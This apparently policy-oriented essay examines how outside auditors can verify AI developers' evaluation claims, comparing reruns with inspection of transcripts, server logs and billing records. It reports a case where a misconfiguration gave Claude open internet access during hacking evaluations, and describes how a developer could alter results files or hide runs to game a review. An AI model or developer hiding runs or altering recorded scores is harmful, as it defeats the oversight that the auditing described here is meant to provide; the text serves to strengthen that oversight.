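As a simple check, the auditor can start an attempt, stop it halfway and see whether it appears in the run log. If it does not, the auditor cannot use the log to confirm that the developer reported all its runs. The auditor can also set an unusual token limit and check that the software records and enforces it. If the new attempts keep hitting connection errors that never appear in the old transcripts, either the environment has changed or the old records omit them.

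A sample of 20 attempts will probably reveal common faults but may miss rare ones. A fault that affects one attempt in ten has an 88 per cent chance of appearing in the sample at least once, compared with 33 per cent for a fault that affects one in 50.

The auditor can test much of the pipeline without using the model. For each task, a short program can carry out a known solution in the practice environment and submit the result. If the scorer records a failure, something is wrong with the environment, the answer key or the scorer. If the developer has no working solution for a task, the auditor should ask whether anyone has shown that the task is possible. The auditor can run known solutions even after the developer has deleted the checkpoint, as long as the developer kept the environment.

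Rerunning a few of a developer's evaluations is a better check on its reported results than running a few new ones. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also had ten business days to test the model, and it ran a few evaluations meant to complement that information. This was a sensible way to judge the model's ability, but if the aim had been to check Anthropic's scores, METR would have done better to rerun a random sample of the 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's published summary, although METR approved the final text.

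### What inspection can miss

The Frontier Model Forum objects that methodology reviews miss faults that appear only when a test runs. In Anthropic's hacking evaluations, for example, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An auditor who read the instructions and the intended design would have had no reason to suspect this.

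Anthropic eventually found the incidents in the transcripts, so the objection is much stronger against a review of plans than against an inspection of what the software recorded during the run. A rerun might not have helped either, because once someone had corrected the configuration, new runs would have looked normal and provided no evidence about the old ones.

Some faults leave no clear trace in a transcript. If a server error makes the model choose poor tokens, or the developer accidentally serves a compressed copy of the model, the auditor may see only that the model makes more mistakes than expected. Replay can detect some of these faults, but only new runs can show how well the model would have performed with a stronger setup.

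The more serious objection is that the audited company makes the records. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's first review of this kind, relied on drafts and other material from Anthropic. METR had to assume good faith for many claims, and accepted that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A developer could change a verdict in a results file in a few seconds, and an auditor who received only that file could not detect the change.

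A rerun has the same problem, because the developer usually supplies the checkpoint, tasks and harness. Inspection lets the auditor compare records that different people keep, which is an advantage over a rerun. To hide an entire run, the evaluation team would have to remove its transcripts, the server's request logs and the computing charges, and other departments normally keep the last two. This makes deception harder but not impossible, particularly if senior managers take part. The comparison also works only if the auditor can retrieve the records directly, without relying on the evaluation team to provide the server logs.

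Reviewers also need the skill to use their access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important, in addition to access. Six reviewers with employee-level access could easily miss a scorer that rejects full sentences if none of them thinks to test it.

Inspection is better evidence than a rerun when the question concerns the original run, such as how many times the developer ran the test or why it excluded a task. It is also better when the suspected fault is in something a rerun would reuse, as with the scorer in task 137. In both cases the auditor needs the full transcripts, logs that the software wrote automatically during the run, and at least one source of records outside the evaluation team's control. An auditor with only a written summary and a one-hour call could criticise the evaluation's design,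 but even a single rerun would be better evidence that the recorded score was accurate.
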